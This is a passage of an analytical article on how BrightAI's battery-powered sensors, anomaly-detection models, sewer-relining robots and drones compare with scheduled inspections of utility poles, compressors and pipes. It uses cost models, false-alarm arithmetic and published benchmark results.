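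Some utilities have evidently decided that more inspections are worthwhile, even though most will find nothing. Consumers Energy found no urgent problem at about 93% of the poles it inspected in 2025 and planned two and a half times as many inspections for 2026. According to BriefGlance, proactive replacements saved its customers $9.6 million in 2025. DTE Energy, also in Michigan, used to replace wooden poles only after they failed, but now inspects them more often and more intensively. Other operators have less choice because regulations set how often they must inspect some of their assets.

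A high share of empty visits is therefore poor evidence of incompetence, but it does show that the operator knows little about its assets between visits. In the example, a free sensor that never made a mistake would cut the yearly cost from $4,125 to $1,000, the price of one trip for each fault. Only $880 of that saving would come from fewer trips. The other $2,245 would come from preventing failures, so even though most visits in the example find nothing, the sensor would be valuable mainly for catching faults that inspectors miss.

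### When the assumptions fail

Inspectors miss some defects. To measure how many, Osmose sent two crews to the same poles, and neither crew knew the other's results (Electric Energy Online, 2025). The first crew recorded what it could detect at each step, from looking to partial digging, and the second excavated fully. In species with thick sapwood, such as southern pine, looking, sounding and boring found on average less than 20% of the poles that should be rejected, according to T&D World's *Poles Apart*. Osmose assumed that full excavation finds every such pole, so the comparison could not measure what excavation misses. Osmose sells full excavation, so it had an interest in this result, but the federal guide also warns that the simpler methods miss underground decay.

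Suppose the inspectors in the worked example caught only half the faults present at each visit. At the same interval, 45% of faults would become failures. The share of visits that found nothing would rise from 66% to 75%, and a quarter of those visits would have missed a fault. The cheapest response would be to visit more often, about every five months, at a total cost of about $6,300 a year. Osmose's *Wood Pole Inspection* also recommends more frequent inspections when the method misses more. It recommends a cycle of 8 to 12 years for Osmose's most thorough inspection, which it claims finds 98% of rejects, and 4 to 6 years for a method that misses 10% to 30%.

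More accurate inspection may greatly reduce storm damage and repair costs. The U.S. Department of Energy cites a comparison of neighbouring utilities hit by the same hurricane. Where inspections were 98% accurate, one-eighteenth as many poles needed replacing as where they were 30% accurate, and restoration cost one-sixteenth as much. Differences in wind or in the age of the poles could explain part of the gap. Still, a utility that now relies on hammers and drills might gain more from digging than from any new technology.

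The model also assumes that crews repair every fault as soon as an inspector finds it. In practice, utilities have to prioritize. RG&E decides when to replace a pole based partly on its age, the number of customers a break would affect and the location's history of outages (RG&E, 2025). Delays can be disastrous. AEGIS's *Utility Wood Pole Maintenance* describes a pole that a contractor had inspected and given the highest level of alert. Later that year, it snapped at its base and started a fire that burned a million acres and killed two people. An alert from a sensor would not have helped either unless somebody had acted on it.

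Faults also often come in clusters, because a storm or a bad batch of timber damages many assets at once. If the faults in the example always arose in pairs, the best interval and the average cost would stay the same, but the share of empty visits would rise from 66% to 78%, because crews would find the same number of faults on fewer visits. An operator can do better than the fixed schedule by sending crews out right after a storm.

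The result depends most on the assumption about the warning period. If every fault gave exactly one year's warning, instead of one year on average, a yearly inspection would catch them all and the yearly cost would be $1,000, the same as with the free, perfect sensor. Continuous monitoring therefore adds little when faults are slow, predictable and visible to an inspector, but much more when some faults take years to develop and others take days.

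## How a sensor decides that something is wrong

Real sensors, unlike the free, perfect one in the example above, cost money, miss some faults and raise false alarms, so they can do better or worse than scheduled inspections. The result depends largely on whether a small battery-powered device can distinguish a failing bearing from a healthy one on a hot day.

### From a reading to a repair

A technician might press a BrightAI sticker onto a gas compressor, close to one of its bearings. BrightAI says the stickers monitor "visual, thermal, and acoustic signals", and it also lists vibration among the signals it uses on Kodiak's compressors. An earlier product page, BrightAI's *Making the Invisible State Visible and Actionable*, gave a much longer list that included pressure, humidity, infrared and smell. Customers were to choose a combination, so a single sticker probably doesn't have them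 all. BrightAI has not published which sensors the standard sticker contains.

The sticker starts in a "learning" mode, gathering readings to build a model of that particular compressor. Within minutes it switches to an "operate" mode and checks new readings against the model, according to BrightAI's *Asset & Site Visibility*. If the bearing later runs hotter than it should, the sticker raises an alert. According to BrightAI, Stateful shows the alert on a dashboard with its priority and supporting evidence, and uses the compressor's history to suggest a likely cause. An operator can turn the alert into a work order for a technician to examine the bearing, and Stateful stores what the technician finds.

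BrightAI has publicly described these steps but not the methods behind them. It does not appear to have published what kind of model runs on the sticker, how often the sticker takes a reading, how unusual a reading must be to cause an alert, or how a technician's finding changes the model. It has also published no detection rate, typical warning period or false-alarm rate, though it promises oil and gas operators that its software will reduce false alarms. According to BrightAI's *Stateful OS*, the company starts with a pilot of three to six months and offers to measure the results against the customer's goals, so some customers presumably know more.

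### Measuring the distance from normal

Most published designs use *anomaly detection*, which means learning an asset's normal readings and flagging departures from them. BrightAI uses the same term, so its stickers probably work in a broadly similar way. In the simplest version, the sensor calculates the average μ of its readings during the learning phase and their standard deviation σ, which measures how much they usually vary. It then gives each new reading x the score

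z = (x - μ) / σ

which is the distance from normal in standard deviations. If the bearing averaged 70°C while the sensor was learning, with a standard deviation of 2°C, a reading of 73°C scores 1.5 and is unremarkable. A reading of 79°C scores 4.5. With the threshold at 4, the sensor would raise an alert.

More advanced systems calculate the score differently but keep the threshold. Nishida, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*, describe a yearly competition to detect faulty machines by their sound. Their entry-level system is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it only on recordings of healthy machines, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar sounds badly, and the reconstruction error is the score.

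A sensor can learn a machine's normal behavior in minutes, as BrightAI claims, at least in easy conditions. In STMicroelectronics' *Anomaly detection in a motor running at different speeds*, a chip learned the normal vibrations of a motor at three speeds. The dataset had 830 normal recordings per speed, each about a sixth of a second long, for a total of less than seven minutes. The model distinguished healthy from faulty vibrations with 99.45% accuracy and needed only 5.7 kilobytes of working memory. But the motor was on a test bench, and engineers had deliberately created the two faults, a misaligned shaft and a magnet held near the motor.

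Unlike a new motor on a test bench, an asset retrofitted with a sensor may have been in service for decades and may already have a fault, which the sensor would learn as normal. Osmose's first inspections rejected almost 10% of poles. If a utility had put sensors on those poles without inspecting them first, nearly one sensor in ten would have learned a dangerously weak pole as normal. It might still detect further weakening, but from the wrong baseline. Comparing each asset with similar ones would help, as would inspecting it thoroughly when the crew installs the sensor.

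The fault also has to change something the sensor can measure. A worn bearing heats up and vibrates, so a compressor is a good candidate for monitoring. Rot in a power pole below the ground line makes no heat and hardly any sound. It makes the pole less stiff, so the pole may sway more slowly in the wind or begin to lean, but wet wood and slack wires can have similar effects. In July 2025, BrightAI (2025) wrote that its sensors detect "early signs of stress or failure" on power poles. It didn't explain which signs, or whether they include rot.

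### Why normal keeps changing

A sensor can't learn how an asset behaves in other seasons from a few minutes of data. Suppose the sensor learned its 70°C average on a day when the air was at 15°C, and that the bearing warms by one degree for every degree of air temperature. On a 25°C afternoon, the healthy bearing reaches 80°C and scores 5, which triggers a false alarm. On a 0°C day, it runs at 55°C. If a fault then adds 12 degrees, the reading is 67°C and the score is -1.5, so the sensor misses the fault.

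Engineers can correct for this by replacing the fixed average with a prediction based on the air temperature and the compressor's load. On the freezing day, the model would predict 55°C, and the faulty bearing would score 6. But the model needs readings from many combinations of weather and load to predict well. This may explain why BrightAI gives two very different learning times. *Asset & Site Visibility* promises minutes, while the July 2025 announcement refers to "a few weeks of initial data" for a new environment. A sticker might take minutes to fit an existing model to one more compressor, while a new kind of site might take weeks. A few weeks don't include both a summer and a winter, and a six-month pilot may not either.

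The sound competition shows how much a change of conditions can matter. For each machine, entrants get 990 recordings of normal operation in one set of conditions and only 10 in another, where the speed, load or background noise may differ. Nishida and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the chance that a faulty recording gets a higher score than a healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. The simpler version of their system had an AUC between 61% and 76% on seven machines in the familiar conditions, but below 50% on four of them in the unfamiliar conditions. The lowest was 38%, which means that healthy recordings of that machine in the new conditions usually scored higher than faulty ones.

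The system is meant as a starting point for entrants to beat, so better ones exist. But the problem also affects much larger models. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) tests a general model for rotating machines at speeds and loads absent from its training data. On one dataset, its diagnoses were 100% correct in four operating conditions but only 54% correct in a fifth. An extra step that adapted the model to the new data lowered this to 39%. The model did well when speeds and loads were close to those in its training data and worse when they were far from them, and the paper recommends retraining it on a few examples from the extremes. A compressor may reach those extremes only on the hottest days, when a false alarm or a breakdown would do the most harm.

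Letting a sensor keep updating its baseline seems sensible because normal readings change with the seasons, but the baseline could also absorb a slow fault. A sensor that compared a bearing's temperature only with last month's would never flag a rise of a tenth of a degree a week. Stateful could reduce the problem by comparing assets with each other, since a heatwave warms every compressor in a field and a worn bearing warms only one. BrightAI advertises models that recognise patterns across assets. This would be a real advantage over separate sensors, although it could hide a fault shared by a whole batch of compressors.

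### Why there are so few failures to learn from

A model trained on data from thousands of failing bearings could learn to recognise them directly, without relying on departures from normal. BrightAI reports more than 12 trillion readings, or about 48 million for each of the 250,000 assets it monitors, equivalent to one a second for a year and a half. But almost all of them presumably come from equipment that was working. If 100,000 poles had 500 faults a year, those examples would still be divided among rot, cracks, vehicle damage and other causes. At that rate, a small utility with 1,000 poles would have only five faults a year.

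A model trained only on data from healthy equipment can flag faults that nobody has recorded before, which is useful because examples of faults are so rare. But it detects unusual readings, which are often harmless. For example, a compressor's readings will differ from its old ones after it starts pumping a different gas mixture or gets a new bearing.

Technicians' findings could gradually train a model to tell the difference, as BrightAI intends. But a crew responding to an alert learns only whether that alert was right. If the model misses a fault, nobody visits, and the model isn't corrected until the asset fails or an inspector happens to come. A company that relied only on visits to flagged assets could therefore measure its false alarms well but would know very little about what share of faults it detected. To measure that, it would have to inspect a random sample of the assets its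 sensors had not flagged.

### Tests of general-purpose models

To deal with the shortage of failure data, BrightAI trains its foundation models on data from all its customers. Researchers have recently tested a related idea using public models trained on large collections of time series, which are measurements ordered by time. If such a model can predict healthy readings for a machine that was not in its training data, an operator could skip the learning phase.

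*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) compared three general-purpose models with much smaller ones fitted to the equipment being monitored, using data from 100 simulated jet engines, real pumps, and electricity meters in buildings. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested one such general-purpose model, TimesFM, on 11 days of readings from 51 channels at a water treatment plant. Each row below compares the better general-purpose model with the best small one.

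| Data | Measure | General-purpose model | Small fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines | AUC | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Pump recordings | AUC | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Building electricity, artificial faults | AUC | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Water treatment plant | F1 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

F1 combines the share of anomalies a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The small models scored clearly higher in three of the four tests. At the water plant, principal component analysis, a statistical method from 1901, scored highest. The electricity result was close, and a small model did slightly better by another measure in the same test.

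Uray and colleagues explain that TimesFM did badly because of the constant relearning described above. They also used the model to forecast each channel from the previous 100 readings, and counted a large forecasting error as a sign of trouble. The error jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between because the model had adapted to the anomaly and was predicting it accurately. Principal component analysis compared every reading with the same seven days of normal operation, so the anomaly continued to stand out. A model like TimesFM might detect a pump being switched off but would probably miss one that had been wearing out for a year.

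This is weaker evidence against BrightAI than it may seem, because neither team tested BrightAI's models or retrained the general-purpose models on the target equipment, which might have improved them a lot. Uray and colleagues also mention another study in which a different foundation model did well on many datasets. BrightAI trains on the kinds of equipment it monitors and then fits a custom model to each asset, and the results suggest that this fitting is essential. The results count more against the idea, which is part of the pitch to investors, that data from one kind of equipment will greatly improve the monitoring of another.

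### Why the model runs on the sensor

BrightAI uses *edge AI*, an AI model that runs on the device that collects the data, instead of sending all of a sticker's readings to a large model in a data centre. One reason is that pipelines and poles are often in places with poor reception. Another is the volume of data. A microphone that takes 16,000 samples a second, the rate in the sound competition, produces almost 3 gigabytes a day at two bytes a sample, while a result of "healthy" or "faulty" needs only a few bytes.

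For a battery-powered sensor, the main reason is energy. Take a lithium cell that holds 8.6 watt-hours, roughly what fits into one AA-sized cell. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so the sensor can use

8.6 Wh / 43,800 h ≈ 0.0002 W

or about 0.2 milliwatts on average. A small LED indicator light can easily use a hundred times as much. Cold weather and the cell's slow loss of charge reduce the budget further.

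Radio takes up a large part of such a power budget. Analog Devices' *Factory of the Future* (2025) reports measurements of a vibration sensor for motors that woke up once an hour. The sensor used more than 0.65 milliwatts when it transmitted its raw data each time, and about 0.3 when it analysed the data itself and transmitted only if something was wrong. It used nearly all of that 0.3 milliwatts while asleep, partly because this version had lights and other parts for testing. At that rate, it would run for a little over three years on the 8.6 watt-hour cell. Analog Devices suggests using two AA-sized cells instead, which would last more than seven years.

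A five-year battery also limits what "24/7" monitoring can mean. According to Analog Devices, five-year battery claims for commercial wireless sensors are usually based on one or a few measurements a day, and most of these sensors sleep more than 90% of the time. BrightAI's stickers very likely sleep for long periods too, especially if they use a camera. An hourly reading is more than enough for a bearing that takes three weeks to fail, but it would miss a ten-second pressure spike unless a simpler sensor stayed awake to catch it. Analog Devices' design includes a second, very low-power vibration sensor that wakes the rest of the device after a shock.

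Sending so little data has drawbacks. If a sticker transmits only when it finds a problem, a lack of signal could mean that the pole is sound or that the battery is flat, so the sticker also has to report regularly that it still works. Sending less also leaves BrightAI with less training data. The "continuous record" of wear that Hawkinson described to Lichtenberg requires collecting the readings, and each one a sticker sends shortens its battery life. BrightAI may compromise by sending summaries, but it hasn't published how much of the data leaves the device.

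### The Electron E1 processor

BrightAI is adding a new chip, the Electron E1, to its devices so they can do more analysis on the same battery. Efficient Computer, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon research, makes the chip. BrightAI was the company's first announced customer, and the partnership was the chip's first real-world deployment, according to GamesBeat's *Efficient Computer and Bright AI focus on intelligent edge*.

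An ordinary processor runs a program one instruction at a time, fetching each from memory, decoding it, and moving the numbers to where it can use them. In *Using a Fabric Architecture, Startup Claims Most Energy-Efficient Processor* (Hertz, 2025), Efficient's chief executive, Brandon Lucia, says that 95% to 99% of the energy a computer uses to add two numbers goes into this preparation. Efficient's E1 processor instead spreads the program's operations over a grid of small computing units. Each unit keeps its operation, runs it when the inputs arrive, and passes the result directly to the next unit, which eliminates most of the fetching and decoding. Programmers can still write in C, because Efficient's software translates their code into a layout for the grid.

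Efficient Computer's *Electron E1 SoC* (2026) lists an efficiency of one trillion operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, a budget of 0.2 milliwatts would allow an average of 200 million operations a second if the processor used all of it. At the full speed of its low-power setting, 5.4 billion operations a second, the chip would use about 5.4 milliwatts and could run for less than an hour a day. That is plenty for a small model. The chip has 4 megabytes of permanent storage, enough for nearly 300 copies of the network that did best on the jet engines in Wen and Chen's tests. The general-purpose model it outperformed takes up 138 megabytes and wouldn't fit. BrightAI's foundation models are presumably too large as well, so the stickers must run much smaller versions or separate models.

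Efficient Computer also claims "up to 100x better energy efficiency" than the competition. Hertz reports a range of 10 to 100 times, from the company's internal measurements, and savings of up to 350 times on some benchmarks. Carnegie Mellon also advertises 10 to 100 times, but it has an interest in seeing its own research succeed. Lucia's explanation makes a large saving plausible, although "up to" describes the best case.

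Cutting the processor's energy use to a hundredth would extend battery life by less than a hundredfold, because the sensors, the radio and sleep mode also use energy. If the processor used half of a sticker's energy, total consumption would fall to 50.5% of the original, and the battery would last almost twice as long. BrightAI's figure of more than five years of battery life must be a projection for any sticker with an E1, because Efficient Computer released the chip only in July 2025.

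### False alarms on 100,000 poles

A utility with many healthy assets needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose it puts sensors on 100,000 poles, of which 500 develop a fault each year. If the sensors detect 90% of the faults, they produce 450 correct alerts a year. If each sensor checks its pole once a day, they also make 36.5 million checks a year, almost all of them on sound poles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check, the utility gets about 3,650 false alarms a year, and only 11% of all alerts are correct. At a rate of 0.001%, it gets about 365 false alarms, and 55% of alerts are correct.

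The utility can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but then it will miss more faults. The next table assumes that healthy readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that a fault raises the reading by five standard deviations.

| Alert threshold (standard deviations) | Daily false-alarm rate | False alarms per year | Chance of flagging the fault on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
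| 3.00 | 0.135% | 49,300 | 98% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 3,650 | 90% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 365 | 77% |

A better method is to keep the threshold at 3 but send a crew only after the same sensor gives alerts on two consecutive days. If the random variation on one day is independent of that on the next, the chance of two false alerts in a row is 0.135% squared, which gives fewer than 70 false alarms a year. The sensor would still flag the fault on 95% of pairs of days, and the utility would lose only one day of warning. This works well for rot but badly for a fault that leads to failure within hours.

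In practice, the variations on consecutive days are correlated. A heatwave or a week of strong wind can push a healthy pole's readings over the threshold every day until the weather changes, so the second alert adds almost no information. The false alarms would also cluster, perhaps a thousand in one week, when crews might already be busy with storm damage. Correcting for weather and load therefore affects the false-alarm rate more than the exact threshold does.

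A false-alarm rate measured during training can also be far lower than the rate on new recordings. In their pump test, Wen and Chen set the threshold so that 5% of the healthy training recordings would exceed it. The results they report for the best method imply that about a third of the healthy test recordings exceeded it too, yet the method found only 59% of the faulty ones. These recordings were short, and a permanent sensor could take many before raising an alert, but the gap between 5% and a third is a good reason to measure false alarms in the field. Even a low error rate, such as the 0.55% for the motor on STMicroelectronics' test bench, can produce many false alarms. If that rate applied to daily checks of sound poles, a utility with 100,000 of them would get about 200,000 false alarms a year.

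A false alarm wastes a trip, but so do most scheduled inspections, and by that comparison even the worse sensor looks good. If the utility inspects each of the 100,000 poles every ten years, its crews make 10,000 inspections a year, and by Osmose's figures for repeat inspections, about 98% of them find no reject. With the worse sensor's 3,650 false alarms and 450 correct ones, the crews would check only 4,100 poles, and 11% of those would have a fault.

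Counting crew days gives a different result. An inspector walking along a line can check about 35 poles a day, so 10,000 inspections take about 290 days. Alerts come from poles scattered across the territory. If a crew could reach four a day, 4,100 alerts would take over 1,000 days. At the lower false-alarm rate, the 815 alerts would take about 200 days. At that rate the sensors would save labour, but only if the utility stopped scheduled inspections altogether and went without the preservative that inspectors apply.

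### When a sensor costs less than scheduled visits

For the asset in the previous section, the cheapest schedule cost $4,125 a year. The asset develops one fault a year on average, a trip costs $1,000, and a failure costs $10,000 more than a planned repair. Now suppose that a sensor replaces all the scheduled visits. It costs $200 a year, including installation and new batteries, and raises F false alarms a year. It detects a share d of the faults, always early enough for a crew to prevent the failure. The yearly cost is

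200 + 1,000F + 1,000d + 10,000(1 - d)

The terms are the device, the trips for false alarms, the trips for real faults, and the failures that the sensor missed.

| Detection rate | False alarms per year | Scheduled visits | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | – | every 0.53 years | $4,125 |
| 90% | 1 | none | $3,100 |
| 70% | 1 | none | $4,900 |
| 70% | 1 | once a year | $4,000 |
| 90% | 3 | none | $5,100 |
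| 100% | 3 | none | $4,200 |

With one false alarm a year, the sensor has to detect at least 79% of faults to save money compared with the schedule. A sensor that detects 90% saves about $1,000 a year, and one that detects 70% loses almost $800. An operator might not notice the difference for a long time, because both sensors would eliminate most scheduled trips in the first month, while the worse one's extra failures would occur only about once every five years per asset.

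The price of the device matters much less here. Each extra percentage point of detection is worth $90 a year, so a sensor that cost twice as much would recover the extra cost by detecting three more faults in every hundred. An operator should ask a supplier about detection and false-alarm rates before price. BrightAI has published neither rate.

If an operator with the worse sensor keeps one visit a year, and the inspector can find the faults that the sensor misses, the cost falls from $4,900 to about $4,000, slightly less than with visits alone. With the better sensor, the same yearly visit would raise the cost from $3,100 to about $3,500. So it makes sense to keep some scheduled visits until the operator has confirmed that the sensor misses few faults, and then to cancel them. The calculation favors the sensor by assuming that every detected fault leaves time for a repair. If a tenth of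 the detected faults led to a failure before the crew arrived, the 90% sensor would effectively be an 81% sensor and would save almost nothing.

The example suits a machine that breaks down often, such as a compressor, but not a wooden pole. If faults give ten years' warning on average, as guessed earlier, Osmose's 1.9% reject rate for repeat inspections implies about 300 new faults a year on 100,000 poles, fewer than the 500 assumed above. If a failure costs $45,000 more than a planned replacement, inspecting every ten years costs about $86 a year per pole, including the failures that inspectors don't prevent. For a sensor with a 90% detection rate and a daily false-alarm rate of 0.01%, and with each alert costing $1,000 to check, false alarms would cost $36.50 a year per pole, correct alerts $2.70 and missed faults $13.50. To beat the inspections, the sensor would have to cost less than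 about $33 a year, including installation. BrightAI once advertised "consumer-level pricing" for its sensors, but it hasn't published a price. At $200 a year, even a perfectly accurate sensor would make sense only on the few poles where a failure would be exceptionally expensive, such as those in dry forest.

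## Robots in pipes, drones over power lines and assistants for technicians

Operators can still try to make each inspection cheaper where a permanent sensor would cost more than it saves, as on most wooden poles. BrightAI sells robots and drones for this purpose. Stanciuc describes them as suited to places too remote or risky for crews. Keeping people off towers and out of sewers is a benefit regardless of the camera's quality. But robots collect no readings between visits, so a fault can still develop unnoticed and cause a failure before the next one.

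Cheaper visits shorten the gaps between inspections. In the earlier example, the asset develops about one fault a year and a crew's visit costs $1,000. Suppose a drone finds every fault for $250 a flight, and a crew then makes a $1,000 trip to repair each one. The cheapest inspection interval falls from about six months to about three, and the yearly cost falls from $4,125 to about $3,040. That is slightly less than the $3,100 for a permanent sensor that detects 90% of faults and raises one false alarm a year.

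About 12% of faults would still become failures. About 80% of the flights would find nothing, compared with 66% of the crew's visits, so an operator with cheap drones should accept more empty inspections than before. This assumes that the drone finds whatever a crew would have found, which is reasonable for some faults but badly wrong for others.

### How crews reline a sewer

BrightAI's best-documented robot project is with Azuria, a contractor with more than 2,000 employees. Azuria relines sewers by building a new pipe inside the old one without digging up the street.

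A crew cleans the sewer, then drives a camera robot through it from a manhole. An operator watches the video and records each crack, root and side connection and its distance from the manhole. In North America, operators commonly use the codes of the Pipeline Assessment Certification Program (PACP), a standard owned by NASSCO, the association of sewer service companies. For example, IR stands for "infiltration runner", a stream of groundwater coming in through the wall. Shared codes let an engineer compare surveys by different contractors and decide which pipes to repair first.

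The crew also measures the pipe, since a liner of the wrong size may wrinkle or fit loosely. It then inserts the liner, typically a tube of felt or fibreglass soaked in resin. The crew either pulls the tube from one manhole to the next or uses water or air pressure to turn it inside out as it advances. Pressure holds the soft tube against the old wall while hot water, steam or ultraviolet light hardens the resin.

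The new lining also covers the laterals, the side pipes that drain houses into the sewer. In the last step, an operator reopens them from the inside with a remote-controlled cutting robot, steering by video that is often partly blocked. BrightAI's *Revolutionizing Pipeline Rehabilitation with Autonomous Robotics*, a case study of the Azuria project, lists missing a lateral, cutting too much away and cutting in the wrong place as the common mistakes. A missed lateral can leave a house with no working drain, and a misplaced cut makes a hole in the new lining.

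### What BrightAI adds for Azuria

BrightAI's sensor head attaches to the pipe robot and is used before and after lining. On the first run, it scans the pipe, and the software builds a digital twin, a model of the pipe's diameter, sags and laterals along its whole length. Azuria's crews used to take these measurements by hand at the entrance. The software also suggests PACP codes and marks in red the problems an engineer or project manager must deal with before lining starts.

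After the lining, a tool called Augmented Cut combines infrared and ordinary cameras to help the operator find each hidden lateral and cut it open. BrightAI doesn't explain what the infrared camera detects. Presumably the liner has a slightly different temperature where it covers an open pipe instead of a solid wall.

This may be the most convincing use of AI in BrightAI's range, because the crew can check within minutes whether a cut is in the right place, while the owner of a monitored pole may wait years to learn whether the sensor works. A mistake also has an obvious cost, so Azuria has good reason to notice whether the tool helps. Jim O'Brien, who manages Azuria's equipment, praises its "game-changing reliability". The case study also claims shorter jobs, fewer errors and faster payment, but gives no figures.

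BrightAI (2024) described a full-day demonstration at Azuria's headquarters in Missouri that June, which simulated a typical project after two years of development. Azuria was then preparing to use the robot in the field, and BrightAI now says the project has moved from pilot to production. It is less clear how much the robot does by itself. The case study uses the phrase "automated cutting" but also describes Augmented Cut as helping an operator, and BrightAI's page about water pipelines still describes "fully autonomous features" as a future development.

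BrightAI's home page goes further, claiming that its AI scans Azuria's pipes for "microscopic wall thinning" before a water main breaks. An ordinary camera shows only a pipe's inner surface, so it can't measure how thick the remaining wall is. BrightAI mentions sound as well as vision, and acoustic methods can measure thickness, but the case study describes only the relining work and doesn't mention detecting thin walls.

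AI also can't make the robot much faster, because PACP limits its speed. BrightAI gave the limit as 30 feet per second, about 20 miles an hour, but it almost certainly meant 30 feet per minute. UNITRACC's *Toronto Assesses Its Assets* (2024), an article about that city's sewer surveys, gives a limit of 9 metres a minute, which is nearly the same. At that speed, driving once through Toronto's 10,600 kilometres of mains would take about 19,600 hours, not counting stops to look at defects. The savings have to come from other work, such as measuring, coding and reporting. BrightAI says the wait while people review the video can last up to several weeks.

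### What the PACP certification covers

In July 2024, BrightAI announced that its Autonomous Pipeline Inspection System had received PACP certification, which the company said "validates the robustness and reliability of our technology". The Azuria case study promises that BrightAI's foundation model will predict and diagnose problems with "PACP-certified" accuracy.

NASSCO has not certified that accuracy. Its *PACP Software* page lists BrightAI's Digital Water 1.0 as having passed the association's test of whether a program can correctly import and export inspection data in the standard format. The same page states that NASSCO does not currently certify automated defect recognition, which NASSCO (2024) defines as software that uses machine learning to identify defects in video images. A program's certificate doesn't cover any such component.

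The certificate therefore gives a city some assurance that a code will reach its database intact, but not that the code is correct. NASSCO also forbids software companies from suggesting that it approves or recommends their products. The certificate still has commercial value because, according to BrightAI, many municipalities require it. NASSCO is working on a rating system for automated assessment software, which would be much more useful for choosing between suppliers.

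### How accurately AI codes sewer defects

Most researchers compare their models on Sewer-ML, a public collection of 1.3 million images from 75,618 inspection videos, released in 2021. Professional inspectors labelled each image as normal or as showing one or more of 17 types of defect or construction feature. In September 2026, *Vision Transformer-Based Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Multi-Label Sewer Defect Classification* (Fang, Wang and colleagues) reported the top result on the public Sewer-ML leaderboard.

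The main measure is a weighted F2 score. For each type of defect, let R be the detection rate and P the share of the model's labels that are correct. The score is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

which counts a missed defect as worse than a false alarm. The benchmark then averages the scores, giving cracks, breaks and collapses about twelve times the weight of settled deposits. The best model reached 65.7%, compared with 58.1% for the runner-up and about 55% for the older published models. For a single type of defect, a model that found 70% of cases and was right in 54% of its labels would score about 66%.

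Models do better at the simpler task of separating clean pipe from damaged pipe. Fang and colleagues' model had an F1 score of 92.7% for normal images. If it made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, it missed about one in twelve defective images and wrongly flagged about 7% of normal ones.

When BrightAI announced the certification, it said its model "reduces over 90% of human reviews" while recognising defects more accurately. Almost half the images in Sewer-ML show a defect, but most of a real survey is probably clean pipe. Suppose 5% of the images in a survey show a defect and a person reviews only those that the model flags. With Fang and colleagues' error rates, the person would review about 12% of the images, and 40% of those would show a real defect. The model would eliminate about 88% of reviews but miss a twelfth of the defective images. A large drop in reviews is therefore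 easy to achieve and isn't evidence that a model is accurate.

The benchmark may understate the models' accuracy. A robot films each crack in many frames, so a model has several chances to detect it. Inspectors also disagree about how to code a defect, and a model loses points whenever its label differs from the inspector's, even if the model's label is correct. However, Fang and colleagues have not tested their models on working robots, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other cities, pipe materials or cameras.

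Results also depend heavily on the test. One of their models was 96.4% accurate on a small dataset from a different inspection device, which had only five categories and one label per image. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) explains that models tend to predict the defects that are most common in their training data and do worse on rare ones. A collapse is rarer than a few roots but matters much more. A buyer who hears "96% accurate" from a supplier should therefore ask how many kinds of defect the test included and how common each was.

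Toronto has tried commercial software on its sewers. Andrews.engineer, the firm that manages the city's inspection programme, gave five videos to three AI vendors. Two of the vendors failed the test, which required them to find every severe defect and to code at least 85% correctly, the minimum that NASSCO sets for a human operator.

The engineers then compared the successful vendor's AI with experienced operators on 5.6 kilometres of sewer. The AI coded 258 minor cracks and the operators coded 88, though operators often skip minor cracks on purpose because nobody will repair them. Both coded similar numbers of severe defects and the same number of connections. According to UNITRACC, the AI's codes for severe defects were also typically more appropriate. These results are encouraging, but the engineers' judgement was the only check on which codes were right. After a three-month trial alongside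 the operators, the engineers began to rely on the AI's coding.

The Toronto engineers were responsible for 2,500 kilometres of pipe over five years. At that pace, covering the whole network would take about 21 years. Faster coding may save money on each survey, but a pipe that starts to crack the year after it is surveyed could still go two decades before the next survey.

### What a drone can see on a power line

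A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, can hover beside a pole and photograph it from several angles. A fixed-wing drone flies like a small aeroplane. It covers many more miles on one battery charge but cannot hover, so it is better for a quick survey after a storm than for examining a bolt.

Many drones also carry an infrared camera, which shows temperature. A loose or corroded connector resists the current and heats up. The heat grows with the square of the current, so at half the load the connector produces a quarter of the heat. A flight on a mild morning can therefore miss a fault that would be obvious on a hot evening, when air conditioners increase the load.

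| Fault | Colour camera on a drone | Infrared camera on a drone | Inspector at the base of the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked insulator or worn hook | usually, at close range | rarely | often too far away to see |
| Overheating connector | rarely | yes, under enough load | no |
| Woodpecker holes, decay at the top | yes, if it shows | no | partly |
| Decay inside the pole | no | no | by sounding and drilling |
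| Decay below the ground | no | no | by digging |

The last two rows matter most for wooden poles. Osmose's comparison showed that inspectors who don't dig miss most of the dangerously decayed southern pines. A drone can only inspect a pole visually. It may spot a rotten top that nobody on the ground would notice, but a utility that replaced digging with drone flights would leave most of its dangerous poles standing. Osmose (2026) itself sells drone flights as "a complement to any groundline assessment". BrightAI's current product page also limits its promise to identifying "visible defects".

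The case for drones is much stronger on tall steel towers. The Camp Fire of 2018, which killed 85 people in California, began when a worn hook failed on a transmission line owned by the utility PG&E. Lichtenberg mentions the fire right after Hawkinson's complaint about wooden poles, but inspecting a hook high on a tower is a different problem. Idaho National Laboratory's *Drones for Maintenance Inspections* attributes the failure to inadequate inspection and considers high-resolution drone images much better than helicopter flights or ground patrols for finding such corroded hardware. Hooks like this usually wear down over decades, so continuous monitoring would add very little to an inspection every few years, provided the pictures were sharp enough and somebody examined them.

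### The Osmose project

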